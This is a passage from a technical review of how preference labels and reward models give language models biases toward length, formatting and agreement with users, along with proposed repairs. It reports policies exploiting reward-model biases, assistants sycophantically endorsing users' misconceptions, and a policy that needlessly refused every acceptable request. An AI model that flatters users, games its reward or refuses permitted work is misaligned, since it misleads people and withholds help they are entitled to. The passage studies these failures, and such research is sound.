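Planting about one pair in 700 caused most of the bias toward lists. For bold text, it took 0.7% of pairs, or at most about 500.

These pairs were unusually effective at teaching the reward model to prefer formatting. The two responses in each pair differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the label, and the cleaned data contained no formatted responses that lost. In ordinary data, a response with bullet points usually differs from the other response in content too, and sometimes it loses. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model is to a clean signal, but it is weaker evidence of how large a natural skew has to be before it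 matters.

For the next stage, the team mostly used a reward model with both biases, trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. (The paper's headline figure of "less than 1%" applies to a single format.) This model favoured bold text in 83% of tests and lists in 80%. Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-N selection and every training method they tried exploited the biases.

Some training methods increased the use of bold text and lists more than others. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy directly to labels, the policy generated five responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. One policy made a single pass over 60,000 prompts, while another trained in three rounds of 20,000 and generated fresh responses each round. After one round, the second policy used about as much bold text and as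 many lists as the single-pass policy, but by the third round it used considerably more. PPO, which also keeps scoring fresh responses, increased this formatting more than the single pass did too.

The idealised formula from the first section suggests why repeated rounds are so effective. The team made the latest policy the new reference point at the start of each round, so the penalty no longer counted changes from earlier rounds. Under the formula, three rounds at a pressure of 10 therefore have the same effect as one round at 30. In the earlier example, where lists are rare at first and 55% of labels favour them, the share of responses with a list would rise from 7% after one round to 81% after three.

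### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined what existing reward models had learned from ordinary data rather than planted pairs. They built counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ, as far as possible, in only one feature: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that traces of rewriting would not affect the result.

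The team made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the public preference dataset Skywork, ranked an average of 39.4% of pairs differently from the human majority. Random guessing would differ on 50%, and the models did worse than that on vagueness and jargon.

How often a reward model favours a feature is a poor guide to whether it is biased, unless we also know how often people favour it. The models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, the most lopsided result the paper highlights, but people preferred structure nearly as often, and models and people disagreed least on this feature, at around 15%. The models scored the verbose version higher only 60.1% of the time, yet their disagreement with people was substantial.

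Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people mildly disliked.

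### Annotators, correct labels or the reward model

As with other shortcuts, the labels that favour length may be mistaken or correct. In either case, the reward model may rely too heavily on a weak correlation between length and preference.

There is plenty of evidence that annotators contribute to the skew, but most of it is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues list several studies in which people tended to choose the longer response, but in ordinary pairs the longer response may well have been better. The counterfactual pairs are a fairer test, and in those people generally did not prefer the exaggerated version, although structure was the main exception. However, these annotators had to justify every choice in detail and were warned that careless work would be rejected. The results therefore show what people prefer when they look closely, and are only weak evidence that annotators in a hurry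 are unbiased.

The results for jargon give some support to the idea that the labels were right. Responses with more jargon tended to win in the training data, but people liked jargon less when it was the only thing that changed. One would expect this if experts use more technical terms and also give better answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that a feature is easier to notice in isolation. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues, which found that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects the information in the extra words.

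The reward model's contribution to the skew is the best documented. On WebGPT, the longer response won 55.7% of the labels, but when Singhal and colleagues scored eight responses to the same prompt, reward and length correlated at 0.72. They also tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs its confidence stayed close to zero, meaning it never really learned to tell the two responses apart. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer response had won. When it was confident and wrong, it had nearly always ranked the longer response higher.

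These explanations are compatible, and probably all true to some degree. The labels are skewed, and the reward model enlarges the skew. It is still unclear how much of the original skew is a mistake, which matters a great deal when deciding how to correct it, because some questions deserve long answers.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Bu and colleagues (2025) that tested two corrections for length bias that ignore whether a prompt calls for a longer response. One balanced the training data by length, and the other separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators had wanted the longer response. A blanket length penalty during policy training can be even cruder. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, training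 failed on two of their three datasets because the reward never rose. On RLCD, the penalty shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, and AI judges preferred them to the unpenalised policy's responses only 44% of the time.

### Repairing the data

To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred half the time at every difference in length. They also tried a method that doesn't use length, adding pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labelled as better than a preferred response to some other prompt, so that the reward model has to account for relevance. The table shows the share of held-out labels each reward model predicted correctly and the correlation between its scores and response length.

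| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched prompts added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length bias but left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it barely changed the correlation with length, although longer responses no longer won more often. Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange, where the policy trained on balanced data wrote shorter responses than its starting point (148 tokens against 203) and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. Using mismatched prompts roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and cut it by about a third elsewhere without reducing accuracy, but the resulting policies still wrote longer responses than the ones they started from.

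Deleting every response that has the feature is simpler still, but it wastes data. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, they lost 57% of their pairs, and the reward model did worse on all four parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They also argue that deletion doesn't remove the bias, because the model trained on the cleaned data favoured bold text in 57.5% of tests. The evidence for this is weak, because with 200 test pairs 57.5% is only just distinguishable from 50%, and a second model they trained after deleting such pairs scored 49%.

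Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples instead. They took training pairs in which neither response had much of a given feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. That label is almost certainly still right, because adding jargon is unlikely to improve a response that was already worse. But these pairs are weaker counterexamples than pairs that differ only in jargon, because the reward model can still fit the label using the difference in quality.

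Retraining on these pairs reduced the average conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Conflict fell most on vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points on length. It rose on structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and on sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had rewarded structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy rather less, so the counterexamples lowered scores that were not too high. Comparing the models with people before adding the pairs would have shown which features did not need them.

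### Repairing the model

ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the labels unchanged and gives the reward model two outputs. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to the labels, while an extra term in the training objective pushes one output to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output, which has absorbed the skew in the labels, and use the other as the reward.

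Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to formatting by counting bold words and list items instead of length. Bold text is rare, so many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. Accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions fell from 98.3% to 84.2%, then recovered to 98% after they grouped the pairs that had the format and skipped the extra term for the rest. The version that corrected both formats favoured bold text in 50.5% of tests and lists in 53%, down from 89% and 92.5%, with little or no loss on any part of RewardBench. On this evidence, the method is a far better remedy than deletion. But it still penalises everything correlated with the feature, including any quality that comes with it, which is what Bu and colleagues object to.

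Other repairs are applied to a finished reward model. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of reward against length across many responses and subtract it from the rewards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead change the values inside the network. They feed the reward model verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers and record h, the vector it computes just before the score. The difference between the average h for the verbose answers and for the concise ones, scaled to a unit vector, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then replace h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h in that direction, and the model computes its score from the result.

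Lamparth and colleagues compared the two methods on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 responses. Across all responses to everyday instructions, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Within prompts, three of the models went from scoring longer responses higher to scoring shorter ones higher. On school mathematics problems, one model's selections fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

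The pooled figure is misleading because it mixes any real preference for length with differences between prompts. Some prompts attract both longer responses and higher scores than others, and a curve fitted across all prompts removes that difference too. Fein and colleagues' method reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.04 and improved the selected responses for four of the five models, but for the fifth it did more harm than the curve. The comparison isn't independent, because Fein and Lamparth led both papers, and they ran the rival method at a single untuned setting.

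All these repairs except the mismatched prompts require someone to identify the feature beforehand. The main difference is that counterexamples can teach a reward model when a feature is unwelcome, if annotators or researchers know when that is, while corrections to the model can only reduce the feature's effect on the reward in every case. Such corrections take less work and suit features that should never be rewarded.

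### Strong reward models in 2026

Fein and colleagues found a length bias in all five recent reward models they tested, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, but in several of the newer models the bias favoured shorter answers. They used mathematics problems because an answer can grow longer without becoming less correct. They compared wrong answers of about 180 words with correct answers of about 170 words and with padded correct answers of about 480. The oldest model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models did so less often, so some correct answers scored below wrong ones only because they were padded.

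The developers of these newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, and they appear to have overcorrected. But on everyday instructions, three of the four newer models still gave somewhat higher scores to longer responses to the same prompt.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, none of which involved formatting. The model favoured the version with a list in 68.5% of pairs before the retraining and in 84% afterwards, although its bias towards bold text weakened.

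Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and explain it with a small model. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and that in the base policy's responses these vary together in some fixed way, following a bell curve. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's average for any other feature by:

change in feature = −β × covariance(length, feature)

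The covariance is positive if the feature tends to rise with length in the base policy's responses, and negative if it tends to fall. Removing the reward for length therefore makes the policy more confident if longer responses are usually less confident, and less accurate if longer responses are usually more accurate. The second case is the mathematical form of the objection about deserved length. Developers can't detect either effect by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of pairs, because the covariance depends on the base policy's responses. The paper proves that a repair can get identical results on such a test with four different base policies, but succeed with one and do harm with another.

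The team looked for the effect in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, against one of the strong reward models, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
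| Average confidence the model stated in its trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedging adds words, which the penalty discourages, and that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. In support of the second point, Fein and colleagues had found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

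The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Most of the damage was to accuracy, which fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4. Nobody checked whether the reward for confidence had caused the drop or whether the policy had begun to refuse questions. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the margin for accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Results might also differ with another base policy or reward model.

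Developers would seldom notice such a side effect because they seldom look for one. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs for biased rewards. Twelve were reported to improve the trained policy or the selected responses, but none was tested on enough other features to rule out a new bias. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two unrelated base policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.

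## Labels that prefer agreement with the user

A preference for agreement is harder to detect in labels than a preference for length or bullet points, which a program can count. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said, and the same sentence can be sycophantic in one conversation and correct in another. Researchers therefore need a person or a language model to identify agreement, and then have to decide how much of it was justified.

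### What Anthropic's labels rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that all of them gave in to users. When a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the preference labels.

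They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or more authoritative. Two of the features concerned agreement with beliefs that the user had stated or implied. Each comparison became a number φ, which was +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were alike. The team then fitted this formula to the labels:

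P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward built from 23 features. Each weight α is the reward gap between two responses that differ only in that feature. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the estimates moved away from zero only as far as the labels supported.

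The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. That is close to the 55/45 preference for lists in the first section, which led to lists in most responses after strong optimisation.

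The regression controls for the other features, so better writing in agreeing responses would not by itself make agreement look preferred. But the regression relies on GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness, and it does not distinguish agreeing with a user who was right from agreeing with one who was wrong.

### Persuasive answers to mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored a response arguing for the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error higher than the sycophantic response. For the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

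Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic response with the fuller correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they had little reason to feel flattered because they were not the users who supposedly held the belief. Their errors look more like failures to notice that a convincing argument supported a false claim.

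The test was deliberately severe, because for each misconception the team generated 4,096 sycophantic responses and used a reward model to pick the most convincing, while the corrections were not selected this way. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a developed argument with a correction that gives no details, so some of it probably reflects a preference for explanation.

The Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the team used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or accept wrong answers that users suggested. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise text that users liked. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

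*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to continue text, but present in every model with further training. That further training includes imitation of written answers as well as preference labels, so the result does not show that the labels are the cause.

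### When agreement is deserved

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement. An AI grader judged whether each user claim was valid, then rated the responses on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92% of the 299 items checked.

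The table shows how often the more agreeable response was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points. Community Alignment, a dataset designed for studying diverse values, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
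| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that annotators generally reward flattery. The preference is weak partly because ties made up most comparisons in two of the datasets and were the largest group in the third. Among pairs that differed, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is slightly higher than the skew towards length in the previous section, so optimisation could amplify it just as strongly. However, these are raw counts that don't adjust for other ways in which the winning responses were better.

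Correct labels can also teach a reward model a shortcut. The researchers point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement with reward in general.

The datasets differ greatly in the last row, and a conjecture from Shapira and colleagues might help explain why. An annotator may favour a response because it matches the annotator's own belief. People who label answers to their own prompts will often share a prompt's mistake, so their labels should produce more sycophantic rewards than those of independent annotators. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, but its overall margin is lower than HH-RLHF's. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and annotators, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

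### How a preference for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues' main contribution is a proof of when training increases sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief. For each response, A is 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it does not (a "correcting" response, for short). Under the idealised policy formula, training changes the share of agreeing responses by:

change in agreement = covariance(A, exp(β × r)) / average of exp(β × r)

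Both the covariance and the average are taken over the base policy's responses. Training weights each response by exp(β × r), so agreement grows exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If a share p of the base policy's responses agree, the formula becomes:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (average weight if agreeing − average weight if correcting) / average weight

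The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy agrees with the user half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees. Weak optimisation therefore increases agreement only slightly if the base policy reliably corrects the user.

When β is small, exp(β × r) is approximately 1 + β × r, which allows a simpler test:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward if agreeing − mean reward if correcting)

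Now the direction depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. To see which labels determine this, suppose we add 1 to the reward of every agreeing response. The predicted label for two agreeing responses or two correcting responses stays the same, because it depends only on the gap between their rewards. The predictions change only for mixed pairs, which have one response of each kind, so only labels on mixed pairs can establish how far apart the two groups should be.

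This argument assumes unlimited data and a separate reward for every response. Real reward models generalise from features that responses share, so if labellers prefer warmth among correct answers, the model could also give a higher reward to warm answers that endorse a mistake. Labels do seem to favour warmth. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but accepted the user's framing no more or less often.

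### Measuring the bias in the labels

For each mixed pair, let q be the probability that annotators choose the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues define the label bias B as the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over mixed pairs, with each response weighted by how often the base policy writes it. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, B equals the difference in mean reward. If they fit it only approximately, the difference is still guaranteed to be positive when B is positive and large compared with the error.

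In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. Suppose the base policy agrees half the time, its corrections are all equally good, and half of its agreeing responses are warm and half are curt. Suppose also that annotators choose a warm agreeing response over a correction 60% of the time and a curt one over a correction 45% of the time. Then B = (0.41 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.10, so training will increase agreement.

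In a second version, 90% of the agreeing responses are warm, and the other 10% are so absurd that annotators choose them only 1% of the time. Agreement now wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. The paper proves that B can be negative at any win rate below 100%, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

| Agreeing responses | Agreement wins mixed pairs | B | Share agreeing at β = 1 | Share agreeing at β = 10 |
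|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half warm, half curt | 52.5% | +0.10 | 54% | 97% |
| 90% warm, 10% absurd | 54% | −0.09 | 57% | 98% |

In this example, a negative B means that training reduces agreement, as expected, only at very weak pressure. The direction reverses when β is only about 0.1, because the policy can drop the absurd agreeing responses and write more of the warm ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the exact condition depends on the highest rewards in each group, and that strong pressure can reverse the direction. B alone is therefore not a reliable check for ordinary training, and an audit should also look at the agreeing responses that annotators like best.

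### How often reward models favour the mistake

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (which concentrates on common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra problems). They introduced the user's bias by having the user either suggest an answer but add "I'm really not sure", or respond to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

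Three public reward models scored 128 responses to each prompt, 64 generated under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The reward models had between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained only on human comparisons.

The agreeing responses had a higher mean reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

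The researchers then used best-of-N selection on responses from a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained to imitate written answers. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training. The best-of-N result is close to what selecting by reward should produce, but it shows that a gap measured on one model's responses can predict how selection changes another's.

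The 30% to 40% figure warrants caution for two reasons. The instruction to support the user may also have changed the length and tone of the responses, and the researchers did not control for either. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one prompt in the paper where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The experiments also start with reward models that were already trained. Nobody calculated B from the labels used to train them, so the evidence for the first step, that biased labels produce a biased reward, comes from the proof and from studies such as Sharma and colleagues'.

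### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward during policy training. Whenever the user's belief is false and the response endorses it, training subtracts a penalty λ:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

They choose λ so that the trained policy agrees no more often than the base policy did. If the agreeing responses have the higher average weight, the penalty is:

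λ = (1 / β) × ln(average weight if agreeing / average weight if correcting)

Otherwise it is zero. The result is the policy that meets this condition while staying closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

For the warm and curt responses, λ at β = 10 is 0.34, more than three times the difference in mean reward, because it has to offset the agreeing responses with the highest reward. With the penalty, the policy agrees half the time, as it did before training. But almost all its agreeing responses are now warm, because the penalty doesn't change how agreeing responses rank against each other.

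The researchers did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty is hard to use in training because it requires reliably detecting agreement, including agreement implied by selective framing, and establishing that the user is wrong. The policy can learn to exploit any systematic errors in the detector.

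Better labels could reduce agreement, not just hold it steady. Suppose annotators checked the claim about muscle and then chose each kind of agreeing response only 45% of the time. At β = 10, agreement would fall from 50% to 12% without any detector. The corrected labels would also help methods that train the policy directly on preferences. However, someone has to establish the facts for each label, and Shapira and colleagues think removing human bias at the source is often infeasible. A penalty is a sensible fallback when a developer has a list of known misconceptions but cannot afford to collect new labels.

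A third possibility is to correct the reward model during training. Ye and colleagues use simple rules or a language model to score each response for shortcuts such as sycophancy, then add a term to the training objective that discourages correlation between those scores and the reward. This can handle several shortcuts at once without changing the labels. But unless the score distinguishes deserved agreement from flattery, the method will also reduce the reward for confirming what a user got right.

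### What annotators could be told

It would help to instruct annotators to check the user's claim before judging the tone of either response. An annotator who reads a warm, fluent answer first may favour it before considering whether it is true. Annotators also need time and access to sources, because the misconception experiment suggests that this instruction will help little on hard questions if crowdworkers cannot look anything up.

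Annotators also need to know that agreement is never a merit in itself. They shouldn't penalise it either, because many responses rightly confirm a valid claim. Annotators can test a preference by imagining that the user had said the opposite. If they would then prefer the other response, although the facts are the same, the preference depends on agreement. Moral questions and claims about personal experience need separate guidance, because annotators often can't look up the answer. For example, a response can acknowledge that a user feels mistreated without confirming that a colleague meant harm.

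The evidence that instructions matter comes from AI judges. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation they gave to the Claude 2 reward model with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N selection consistently produced less sycophantic responses with this exchange than without it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the opposite kind of instruction. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, and trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. When the judge's written criteria emphasised such a value, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played it down. This effect is modest, given that the researchers picked the values to produce it. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate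 agreement and sometimes reduced it.

Neither experiment shows what human annotators would do. Testing whether these rules work would require giving two groups of people different instructions for labelling the same pairs, which neither team did. The low margins in Community Alignment may partly reflect how its annotators understood their role, but its annotators and examples also differed.

### Strain as a possible cause

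Instructions would have less effect if the annotators' condition influenced what they preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that it does in their proposal for auditing preference data, the source of the first section's example of stressed annotators. They distinguish this influence from sycophancy in the usual sense, since a strained annotator might favour immediate, intense reassurance whether or not the response endorses anything the user believes.

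They describe two ways this could happen. Workers might move between preference labelling and screening harmful content, and carry the strain from one task to the other. Or the conversations they compare might themselves be distressing.

The evidence so far is indirect. Most public reports of psychological strain concern content moderation and safety labelling, and there is reportedly less direct evidence about preference ranking, especially for supportive dialogue. Public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator had seen earlier, and many do not reliably identify the annotator.

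The proposed audit therefore looks for traces in the output of publicly available models, such as how early and how strongly a response validates the user, and how much of the response this takes up before any advice. The proposal includes plans for a pilot study and thresholds for its results, but these features have not yet been shown to be a valid measure. Even a clear finding would be hard to interpret, because well-rested annotators might also like warm answers. A company with complete records could run a stronger test by comparing the same annotators' choices on similar pairs before and after distressing work.

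## What written guidelines can and cannot rule out

If annotators are told only to "choose the better answer", they have to decide for themselves how much an extra paragraph is worth and whether praise for the user counts. Written guidelines let a team settle these points before labelling begins, instead of leaving them to annotators' habits. The 2019 instructions for summaries did not mention copying, and annotators rewarded it. Later teams at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote much more detailed instructions. These helped with the shortcuts the writers had thought of, but gaps in the instructions, and sometimes the rules themselves, led to new shortcuts.

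### InstructGPT's instructions

The InstructGPT team asked annotators whether a response was helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful response answered the question the user meant to ask, without rambling or repeating the question. A truthful one contained no invented details and corrected false premises. When the criteria conflicted, annotators usually had to rank the more truthful and harmless response higher. They could instead choose a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

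These published instructions come from the final evaluation. For the training labels, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the opposite order would have required deciding what the model should refuse, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one annotators used to judge the finished model. The finished model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which the team calls perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

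OpenAI chose its roughly 40 annotators with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and listed the groups whose sensitive speech they said they could recognise. The chosen annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same sources without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening can't explain the level of agreement. All 19 annotators who answered a survey said the instructions made clear what to do, yet annotators made different choices in more than a quarter of comparisons.

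OpenAI told annotators to reward humility about what a model can know, which may have created a new shortcut to high reward. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed some factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. The team suspects that annotators rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned this preference.

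The model also accepted false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The evaluation instructions covered this case, but the team suspects that few training prompts contained a false premise. A rule can't affect the reward if annotators rarely see a case where it applies.

### Gaps in more detailed instructions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators fall back on personal biases when instructions are underspecified, which can make the model overcautious or judgmental. In one of the paper's experiments at OpenAI, some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A rule to match the hotline to the user's country would have solved the problem, but someone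 had to notice the problem before writing the rule.

A more serious failure came from an incomplete instruction about which responses to collect. Annotators generated four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The team asked for a diverse set but did not specify how often sets for acceptable requests should include a needless refusal. Only a third of these sets contained one. In the safety data as a whole, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The trained policy then refused every acceptable request in the test set, although safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

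The annotators need not have made any mistakes. In the pairs they labelled, the refusal was usually the better response, just as moving the spoon back usually brought it nearer the mouth in the simulated feeding task. If a reward model's scores depended only on whether a response refused, a three-to-one preference for refusals would give a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10. That is more than five times the gap from a 55% preference for lists. The team repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker responses to each acceptable request with a refusal. Guidelines therefore have to cover which responses are compared as well as how to judge them.

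### Asking about one rule at a time

Annotators also have to guess when criteria are broad. The InstructGPT team at first asked its annotators whether responses were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content.

DeepMind made this the basis of its method for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, each understandable on its own. An annotator read one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several responses. The team trained one reward model on the rule labels and others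 on the preferences, and used both kinds to train Sparrow. When annotators tried to make the trained model break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

Some rules covered errors that annotators might not otherwise penalise, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. The rule against financial advice made an exception for general questions about investment, which helps prevent overcaution. Annotators also tried to get the chatbot to break the rules, which produced examples where each rule mattered. InstructGPT's training data apparently lacked similar examples for false premises.

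But annotators still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous requirements and partly to annotators lacking knowledge or context. Rules for single responses also miss patterns that appear only across many responses. The team found that training improved Sparrow's rule-following but could amplify unfair differences between groups of people, which no annotator would see in one conversation.

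Mu and colleagues split the judgment further and gave it to a language model. They turned a policy on sensitive requests into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. A grader model estimates φ, the probability that each statement is true, and training uses this reward:

total reward = ordinary reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

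The ordinary reward comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels. To set the weights w, the team generated several responses to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and ranked them using the policy's rules. Fitting adds a penalty whenever a better response's total reward does not exceed a worse one's by at least 1. Fitting takes minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of request. The researchers labelled just 518 responses themselves, to tune the grader's instructions.

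They then compared three large models. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Source of the training signal on sensitive requests | Responses free of disallowed content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 94% | 98% |
| Human labels, after the repair | 100% | 85% |
| Rule-based reward | 97% | 97% |

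The human labels produced the safest model, but it refused 15% of acceptable requests. Vague instructions probably don't explain this, because the annotators had detailed scoring guidelines and months of experience with similar ones. A more important difference is that the reward model had to learn the rules from labelled examples, so the mix of examples mattered. The rule-based reward directly penalises the policy for each needless refusal.

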